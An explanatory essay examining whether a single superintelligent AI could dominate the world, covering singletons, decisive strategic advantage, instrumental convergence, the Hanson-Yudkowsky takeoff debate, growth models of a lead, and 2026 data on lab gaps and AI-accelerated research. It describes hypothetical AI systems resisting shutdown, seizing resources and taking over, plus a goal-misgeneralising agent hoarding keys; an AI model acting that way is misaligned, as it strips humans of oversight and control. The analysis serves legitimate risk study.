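# Could a single superintelligent AI come to dominate the world, and can it be avoided?

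## What domination by one AI would mean

A single artificial intelligence (AI) system would dominate the world if it had the final say over every government, company, person and other AI system, and nobody could take that power back. The fear that this could happen is nearly as old as the field of AI. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. He pointed out that it could design still better machines, and worried whether it would be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

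Much of the disagreement depends on what a few terms mean. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system that outdid the leading specialists in chip design, virology, diplomacy and fraud would qualify, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster. The definition does not depend on what the system is for or whether it has aims.

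An agent is an AI system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal. A language model on its own is not much of an agent, but the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a common way to turn one into an agent. A user states an objective in plain words, the model draws up a plan, and the software around it carries out the plan and revises it as results come in.

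An AI service performs a bounded task with bounded time and resources and delivers a result. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler gives the example of translation, in which the system receives a text, returns a translation and stops. Such a system might draw on more history, chemistry and psychology than any human translator knows and still use that knowledge only to translate the text.

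Recursive improvement means AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Drexler points to 2017 experiments in which researchers used automated search to find better network designs and training algorithms. Engineers can build these improvements into the next system, which may then help them search faster.

A misaligned system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) retells the case of a game-playing agent trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and in levels full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad also points out that even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. A system must be much more than misaligned to be dangerous, but it doesn't have to be conscious. *Superintelligence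 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) stresses that a system can learn strategic behaviour whether or not it has any inner experience of strategy.

### The singleton and the decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

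Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligence, and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and enforce it. A singleton therefore need not be a tyranny or even a machine. It could let its inhabitants pursue very different goals and be almost invisible in daily life. A government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if there were an independent space colony within reach, because the colony would be outside it. Bostrom saw attractions in a singleton that could end arms races, and he thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

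A state that ruins its own economy loses ground to other states. Its people emigrate, its neighbours may invade, and its reformers can copy better-run countries. None of these corrections would work on a bad singleton, because there would be no other states. Bostrom added that surveillance and other security technology might let a singleton suppress every internal challenge for good. That possibility is why people fear lasting control and not just temporary dominance by a very powerful AI.

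Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares humanity's position alongside a superintelligent AI to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. An agent could gain this kind of control if it had what the book calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. If the agent uses that advantage, the result may be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

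America's monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 shows how hard it is to recognise a decisive advantage. In the online discussion *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one reader thought the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities early and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Nobody can settle this disagreement, because the only sure way to test a decisive advantage is to use it. A third reader said that a government facing even odds of supremacy or ruin would probably decline the gamble, but an AI without human caution might accept it.

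Whether an AI could dominate the world also depends on how capable its rivals are. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's website, notes that a technology good enough to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. Superintelligence therefore does not by itself give an AI a decisive advantage, since it might have none over equally superintelligent rivals.

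### Why an agent might seek power

An AI might seek control even if nobody built it to want power. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) starts from the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A system whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would have reason to avoid being switched off or given a different goal, because either would mean fewer decimals. It would also have reason to improve its reasoning and hardware, and to acquire matter and energy to build more hardware. The same subgoals follow from other final goals, such as making paperclips or counting the grains of sand on a beach, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. People matter to such a system because they currently own the resources and might switch it off.

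Setting a modest goal does not obviously help. An agent whose only goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check the count repeatedly.

Bostrom himself limited the claim. An agent among others of similar power may find that expansion is not worthwhile, or that the others have already taken everything. He also wrote that nobody yet fully understood how such agents would reason about one another. Self-improvement would be enormously valuable in one special case, when an agent has open-ended goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

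Thorstad objects that the argument moves from one claim to a much stronger one. It is easy to accept that power would help with many goals. It is less certain that agents with many different goals will therefore seek power, and even less certain that they will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The fear of AI domination depends on this last claim. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things as well.

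Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put part of the argument on a mathematical footing. They defined the power of a situation as, roughly, how well an agent could expect to do from there on if one did not know its goals:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state and $R(s)$ is the reward for being in it. $V^*$ is the total reward the best course of action would bring, with later rewards counting for less according to the discount rate $\gamma$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the different rewards the agent might care about, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

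Suppose an agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right that offers more options, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. If it values shutdown at 3, two states on the left at 2 each and two on the right at 1 each, it will shut itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s makes the agent go right, and swapping it with one of the 2s makes the agent go left. Turner and colleagues proved that, across all such swaps, keeping more options open is the best choice at least as often as closing them off.

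Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland now offers more options than either room, so according to the theorem, the agent would tend to enter it. Either agents are very easy to contain, or counting states is a poor guide to what they will do. This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, because training shapes a system's goals and they are not picked at random. Thorstad's evidence that real systems would behave well is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could state those reasons, but not what a far more capable agent would do when they conflicted with its goals.

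Tarsney rebuilt the argument with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and reached an intermediate conclusion. Extra options can never lower the best result an agent can expect, so there is some truth in the idea that power attracts agents of every kind. But it is often impossible to say which of two positions is more powerful. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid it, to the second, where its chance of doing so is 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/4 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/9.

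This ambiguity disappears near the highest levels of power. Whatever an agent wants, being able to bring about any outcome at will is at least as good as any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. But Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little when even the strongest agent cannot hope for that much power, and when pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things it values. If he is right, keeping total control out of reach also weakens an agent's reason to seek it. He adds that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, thought it too weak to make anyone nearly certain that misaligned AI seriously threatens humanity's future by seeking power, or nearly certain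 that it doesn't. Formal work since then has done little to change that conclusion.

### Who would be in control

Discussions of AI takeover often conflate three possible outcomes. In the first, an AI rules for its own ends, regardless of what its makers wanted. In the second, people rule through an AI that obeys them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which one country, company or person holds almost all global power. In the third, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes, many AI systems gradually displace people from work and decision-making, without any single ruler.

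The different kinds of domination need to be distinguished because a remedy for one can make another more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which an AI that reliably serves human goals can also give the people who control it more power than anyone could safely hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) compares experts who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world with those who expect superintelligence to destroy or disempower humanity. The two camps largely agree on how fast and how far AI will advance, but they disagree about whether the builder can keep control of it.

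An AI that ruled the world and a small group that ruled it through an obedient AI would both be singletons in Bostrom's sense. The classic fear is of the ruling AI, although the group would take power in much the same way.

### The chain of conditions

For one AI to end up ruling for its own ends, five things have to be true.

1. A lead appears: one AI system gets ahead of all the others.
2. The lead grows faster than rivals can close it, most plausibly through recursive improvement.
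3. The lead turns into control over people, machines and territory, which being clever does not automatically bring.
4. The system acts as one agent, with its copies and parts all working toward the same end.
5. Nobody stops it, whether by catching up, by switching it off or with defences prepared beforehand.

Preventing any one of these five conditions is enough to avoid the outcome. If each had a four-in-five chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. But the conditions are not independent. A lead that grew fast enough would make control easier to take and leave everyone else less time to react, so anyone convinced of the second condition has reason to think the third and fifth more likely.

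Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) distinguishes several routes to a decisive advantage, including slow ones in which people hand control to AI because it benefits them. More than one route can be under way at once, and a safeguard that blocks a sudden takeover may do nothing about a gradual one. Disaster is also possible without domination. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala coined the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to threaten human society with catastrophe, though not necessarily large enough to dominate the world. An AI that tried to take over too early and failed could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

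The main counter-proposal comes from Drexler, who disputes the last two links in particular. In a 2019 report, he argues that AI can reach superintelligent ability as a growing collection of bounded services, some of which develop new services, without one agent at the centre. He also argues that if the world had used these services to prepare its defences, a superintelligent agent that came later would not necessarily take over.

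## How a short head start could become an overwhelming one

Much of the fear of domination by one AI rests on the second condition, that a small lead would widen by itself. Irving John Good thought that once machines could design better machines than people can, an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century, but no one did.

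The argument also doesn't show how much better each machine would be than the last. If the first redesign made a machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, endless redesigns would make it only about a fifth better than the original. The argument doesn't show that one project's machine would leave everyone else's behind either, since rivals might go through the same explosion a few months later.

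### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether a short head start in AI could become an overwhelming one. Their long series of blog posts was later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help improve its other tools, and it keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. As far as Hanson knew, Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along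 with hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

Hanson also argues from history in *Foom Debate, Again*. He counts only three times in the last few million years when overall growth rates jumped suddenly and stayed up: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, the gains spread more equally than before, which he attributes to better ways of sharing innovations. Dozens of other factors came and went over the same period without causing a jump. He therefore wants a specific reason to believe that an AI's ability to change its own design would cause one, and would do so for a single cheap project in about a weekend. Hanson calls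 this evidence useful but weak, which seems right given that it rests on three cases.

Yudkowsky thought these comparisons missed what was new. An AI that understood its own design would be improving its own ability to make improvements, which he thought Engelbart's team had been unable to do. Evolution had produced cats and butterflies while hardly changing how evolution itself worked, and people had produced science and industry with brains they could not redesign.

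Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who spends the interest gets the same amount every year, while someone who reinvests it gets compound growth. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall quickly or to improve too fast for people to follow, because a pace they could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader replied that the interest rate in a compound-growth equation can take any value, so the equation has no dividing line between fast and slow growth. This is a strong objection, since an economy growing at 2% a year also reinvests its output, and nobody calls that an explosion. Yudkowsky declined to predict the curve in numbers because he expected bottlenecks and sudden windfalls that no formula would capture.

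An AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting computers or taking over badly defended ones, whereas human ancestors' brains took five million years to grow about fivefold. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made the AI improve itself only ten times faster, he thought that might be enough to turn slow self-improvement into a runaway process.

Hanson listed conditions under which the best competitor in any field pulls far ahead of the second best. Success has to depend on a few crucial design choices, early wins have to help with later ones, and information must not leak. It also helps if competitors don't share standards or buy their inputs from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added a few more, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. They disagreed about which of these conditions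 would hold for AI.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the question in terms of $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium eventually produces. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a $k$ of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same $k$ on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

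Yudkowsky asks what the equivalent of $k$ would be for effort that an AI spends on improving AI. If each further gain needed exponentially more computing power, progress would fizzle out. If the value were just above 1, economic growth would speed up over months or years as AI joined the economy. If it were far above 1 and the returns arrived quickly, there would be an intelligence explosion. His main evidence against a fizzle is that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step from early hominids to modern humans. But this evidence concerns brains and natural selection, so it is a weak guide to how much a research team would gain from its next million experiments.

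Yudkowsky then took up a question that Hanson had pressed on him. If knowledge helps produce more knowledge, why hasn't the most advanced country left all the others behind? He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans left chimpanzees behind because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thought AI could go either way. If projects kept their methods secret and their designs were too different to share improvements, a seven-day lead might become a huge one, and the leader could shut down or restrict every competitor. No project would get far ahead if AI systems could easily trade improvements. He leaned towards the first outcome because he expected the returns to be very large, but the progress of open-source chess programs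 had persuaded him that Hanson's version was "not completely unthinkable".

### What three months are worth

A simple model helps to separate these claims. Let $S$ be an AI system's capability, counted for instance as the amount of research it can do in a day, and suppose it improves at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=c\,S^{p}$$

The constant $c$ scales the rate of improvement, and the exponent $p$ determines how strongly that rate depends on current capability. A follower $L$ months behind on the same path now has the capability the leader had $L$ months ago, so the leader's advantage is the ratio $S(t)/S(t-L)$.

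At $p=1$ the system improves at a rate proportional to its capability, as in Yudkowsky's bond, so capability doubles at a regular interval $T$ and the ratio stays at $2^{L/T}$. At $p=0.5$ capability grows as the square of the time since the start, and the ratio falls towards 1. At $p=2$ each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinite capability on a definite date. When the leader is $m$ months from that date, the ratio is $1+L/m$. The results for a three-month lead are as follows.

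| $p$ | Situation | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months after the leader's start | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 year after | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 years after | 1.1 |
| 1 | Capability doubles every 6 months | 1.4 |
| 1 | Doubles every month | 8 |
| 1 | Doubles every two weeks (half a month) | 64 |
| 2 | 1 year before the leader's blow-up date | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 month before | 4 |
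| 2 | 1 week before | 14 |

The middle rows show that the ratio stays constant under exponential growth ($p=1$), which may be surprising. Exponential growth turns a three-month head start into an overwhelming lead only if the doubling time is already short compared with three months. For the ratio to keep growing without limit, $p$ must be above 1. No real system would reach the infinite value, because it would run out of chips or electricity first, so a great deal depends on how far it gets before then.

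A lead can also be measured by the absolute gap, which at $p=0.5$ keeps growing even as the ratio shrinks. In suitable units, the leader is ahead by 36 to 9 after six months and by 3,600 to 3,249 after five years. If winning depends on relative strength, the follower has almost caught up by then. But if the winner is whoever first crosses some threshold, such as inventing a weapon with no known defence, a three-month lead might still be enough.

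$S$ also combines very different abilities into one number. An eightfold lead could mean eight times as many competent programmers or one strategist unlike any before. Yudkowsky points out that an AI could be very good at computer science before it was any good at manipulating people. The size of the lead depends on the units. On a test where every doubling of $S$ adds ten points, an eightfold lead is 30 points. The model also assumes that the follower never copies anything and that the leader never stops for safety checks. It leaves out people, factories and armies, so we can't tell from a ratio of 64 alone who would win a conflict.

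### Whose progress speeds up

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that today's close race between AI companies could be misleading. The leading companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability than it does now.

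Suppose two companies are three months apart and both double their systems' capability every six months, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.4. Then the leader's AI gets good enough at research to cut the doubling time to one month. The follower needs three more months to reach the same point, during which the leader doubles three times. By the time the follower speeds up too, the leader is ahead by a factor of 8. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead at that stage would soon have far more powerful AI than any competitor, though she says this depends heavily on how fast progress becomes. If no other system could defend against the leader's AI, people would have to rely on that same AI for protection from it.

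The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had used similar reasoning in 2019 to argue that one company could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress were spread over several years and many companies. Many people who expected this kind of progress thought it would rule out such an advantage. Kokotajlo reasoned that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world in technology could probably have conquered it. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give a similar advantage. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology, and a company might maintain one by keeping its discoveries secret for a few years.

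*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took four years, progress would be 25 times faster than usual, and a three-month lead would equal about six years of progress at the usual rate. That is a large advantage, but much less than Kokotajlo's 30 years, which would require a lead of more than 14 months at that pace.

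In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later wrote that his original argument had confused the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks with the time the follower needs to catch up. If each project relies only on its own discoveries, they behave like two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

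As a rough example, a company that is 90 ideas ahead has a three-month lead if its rival picks up 30 ideas a month from published research. If AI speeds up everybody's research and the rival starts picking up 300 a month, the same 90 ideas give the company a lead of nine days.

Cotra's argument and Kokotajlo's correction are therefore compatible, because they describe different sources of the speed-up. Cotra's calendar gap holds steady if the leader's own AI does most of the accelerating and the follower has to wait until it has built something equally good, but it closes as progress speeds up if the acceleration comes from tools and discoveries that everyone can use. One of Cotra's proposals would push the world towards the second case. She wants the law to require AI companies to sell access to any model they use internally, which would let rivals do research with the leader's best model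 too.

Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. One reader suggested that secrets might last longer relative to the pace of research, because leaks and spying depend on people, who would not speed up as much as the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He was much more sceptical that a company could do the same.

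A lead over the nearest laboratory may not be enough to dominate the world, partly because the leading project would start out small. In the discussion that KatjaGrace hosted, Christiano considered a project that begins with about a billion dollars. If it became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and after a 10,000-fold increase it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. A project could therefore be 8 or even 64 times ahead of its nearest rival and still be far from outweighing everyone else. Christiano allowed that if AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90% of them. He thought this unlikely, especially if people saw it coming.

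### How many rounds fit into the lead

AI research comes in rounds, and someone has to train and test each new system before it can help with the next. If every round multiplies capability by $g$ and takes $\tau$ months, a lead of $L$ months is worth

$$g^{L/\tau}$$

Whether a short lead becomes overwhelming depends on how far ahead the leader starts, how long each round of improvement takes, how much each round gains, and whether later rounds gain as much as earlier ones. The leader's capabilities have to double in much less time than the length of its head start.

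Training runs make it hard for a short lead to become an overwhelming one. If a new model takes four months to train and is twice as capable as the last one, a three-month lead makes the leader only about 1.7 times as capable as the follower, and the follower reaches the leader's starting point before the leader finishes training its next model. Early writers could ignore this delay because they imagined an AI rewriting its own program and running the new version immediately. Large language models store most of their ability in billions of numbers that training sets gradually, so an AI that thinks of a better training method still has to wait for the training.

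Engineers can improve an AI within days, without training a new model, by changing the software around it, including its tools, its instructions and the way many copies divide up a job. If each weekly round of changes made the system 5% better, it would be 1.9 times as good after three months. At 20% a week, it would be nearly 11 times as good. An AI that could keep learning while it worked, as people do, might also improve without a separate training run. It is unclear how long such gains would continue before the underlying model limited them. People have had little success at making themselves much cleverer by improving their thinking habits, but the same may not be true of AI.

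If each round of improvement yields less than the last, shortening the rounds helps less. The best-known patterns in AI training suggest that gains will shrink, because each further fixed reduction in a model's prediction errors requires multiplying the computing power. But computer chips improved exponentially for decades, even though each generation was harder to design than the last. Neither trend settles what would happen if AI did the research, because people did nearly all of the research behind both.

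### What could slow the leader down

The exponent $p$ need not be a guess. Economists who study innovation often use an equation of this kind, in which progress depends on research effort $R$ and on how much harder new ideas become to find:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=a\,R^{\lambda}S^{1-\beta}$$

Here $a$ is a constant. If $\lambda$ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, for instance because they duplicate one another's work. A larger $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If AI takes over all the research and $R$ rises in proportion to $S$, the equation becomes the earlier one with $p=1+\lambda-\beta$, and growth runs away if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. This is the same as $r>1$, where $r=\lambda/\beta$ is the number of times capability doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort.

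Small disagreements about these numbers have large consequences. With $\lambda=0.7$, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises $r$ from 0.7 to 1.4, and the leader's advantage grows without limit instead of fading. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite 2025 work by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, among other sources, for the idea that AI advances could feed back into AI research in this way. They explain that the idea appeals to people who want their country to race because a decisive advantage would seem close once AI can substantially accelerate AI research. They doubt that winning such a race would allow complete domination of the losers.

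Past data are a poor guide to $r$ because research teams and their computing budgets grew together, which makes it hard to tell how much progress came from more and better researchers and how much from bigger experiments. If the experiments contributed a lot, an estimate that credits only the researchers will be too high. Millions of AI systems replacing those researchers would then have long waits for the same chips to run their experiments.

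Slow experiments would limit how much AI could speed up research. Suppose experiments that AI cannot shorten take up a fifth of a research project's time. If AI did everything else ten times faster, the whole project would go 3.6 times faster, and even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would go only five times faster. Better ideas could partly ease this limit by making experiments smaller or more informative. The leader could also buy or steal more computing power, as Yudkowsky suggested, but new chip factories and power stations take years to build. His own explosion scenario depends on the AI making large gains before it has to wait for new factories or power stations.

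Secrecy can also slow a company down. Selling access to its best system helps its rivals with their research, but it also earns money for more chips. If the company keeps the system to itself, it gives up that income, and competitors who share and trade may overtake it. Yudkowsky thought the choice would depend on how quickly a discovery brought results. A company would have no reason to sell a discovery that would give it control of the world within five seconds, but selling would usually make more sense if the benefits took five years to arrive.

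Imitation could limit the lead even if the leader's growth never slowed. Suppose a follower can copy each of the leader's advances within a month of its discovery, either by stealing it or by reading about it and working out the rest. The follower is then never more than a month behind, however large the original head start was. If capability doubled every month, the leader would be twice as capable as the follower, whereas a three-month lead without copying would make it eight times as capable. But if capability doubled every week and copying still took a month, the leader would be about 20 times as capable as a follower that copied everything.

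## How far ahead the leading AI is, and how much AI speeds up AI research

The value of a head start depends on how long a follower needs to catch up and how fast the leader improves in the meantime. Researchers can now estimate both, although most of their tests cover tasks with clear right answers.

### The gap between the leading companies

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average would be misleading, because different models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch instead estimates a capability $C_m$ for each model and a difficulty $D_b$ for each benchmark, and looks for the values that best fit the known results under the formula

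$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. Only the difference between $C_m$ and $D_b$ affects the expected score, so the zero point is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, and a model with 174 points is not "3% better" than one with 169.

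Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, set a record score of 174, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. Epoch AI found that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, the 5-point gap between the two models equals a little over four months of progress.

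OpenAI caught up in less than four months. Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported on November 17 that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Fable 5.2. OpenAI must have been well on the way to it when Anthropic set the record, so the 5-point lead measured the gap between two models rather than between the two companies. In June the lead was only one point, with Anthropic's Fable 5 at 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. ProPakistani reported that this was the first time Anthropic had led the index since June 2024.

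Converting points into months is rough for other reasons. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from 133 to 138, so the uncertainty about one model's score can be as large as the gap between two models. The rate of progress may also have changed. The record rose by 13 points between June and November, compared with about 6 on the earlier trend. If the top score is now rising twice as fast, a 5-point gap equals only about two months.

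Equal scores don't always mean equal usefulness either. When Epoch's staff gave the models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so that anyone can download and run the models. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index on December 3, 2026.

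Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, rather than four. One likely reason for the difference is that the top score rises in jumps and has recently risen faster than the old trend.

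The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten months when they are secret. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by 4o4-ai, thinks that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. The longer estimate is therefore probably closer to the gap that matters for research.

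Open models have caught up with earlier leaders. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks into one score. Meta's open model Llama 2 scored 40, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76, and no open model closed that gap until July 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and seven months later DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model, came within two points of it. By then OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models, so a follower that catches up with one model has not necessarily caught up with the company that made it.

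### Models that the public cannot use

All these comparisons could miss the most important lead, because a company can use its best model for research before outsiders can test it. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

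There is little evidence on how long models usually stay internal. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Fable 5 came out about three months later, on June 9, when Artificial Analysis (2026) published its scores. These were different models, so the three-month gap is only weak evidence of the usual delay. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) and released it to everyone on October 13. But the announcement date doesn't show how long Google's researchers had already been using the model.

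Outside testers never get access to some models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Fable 5, which Anthropic did release, was still hard to score because its safeguards passed some requests to an older, weaker model. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in one of Artificial Analysis's tests.

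If a company's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, the gap would be 3.5 points at the old rate of progress and 7 points at twice that rate. Anthropic and OpenAI could tie in public while one of them had a clear lead in private. Their internal models could also be equally strong, in which case both companies would be further ahead of everybody else than their public models suggest, but neither would lead the other. Laws that made companies sell access to their internal models would remove much of this uncertainty.

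### How fast Anthropic is improving

The most detailed study of the speed of AI research comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

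Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

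The unreleased models make a large difference. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The internal models' scores rule that out. He adds that an earlier estimate, made before the newest internal models were available, was about 1.7.

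Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that three out of four measures of capability were accelerating, and attributed this to reasoning models. Anthropic noticed an upward bend in its own scores when it built Mythos Preview, but credited human research advances, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the data scientist Ben Lorica (2026) notes that METR was confident in ruling out one alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute.

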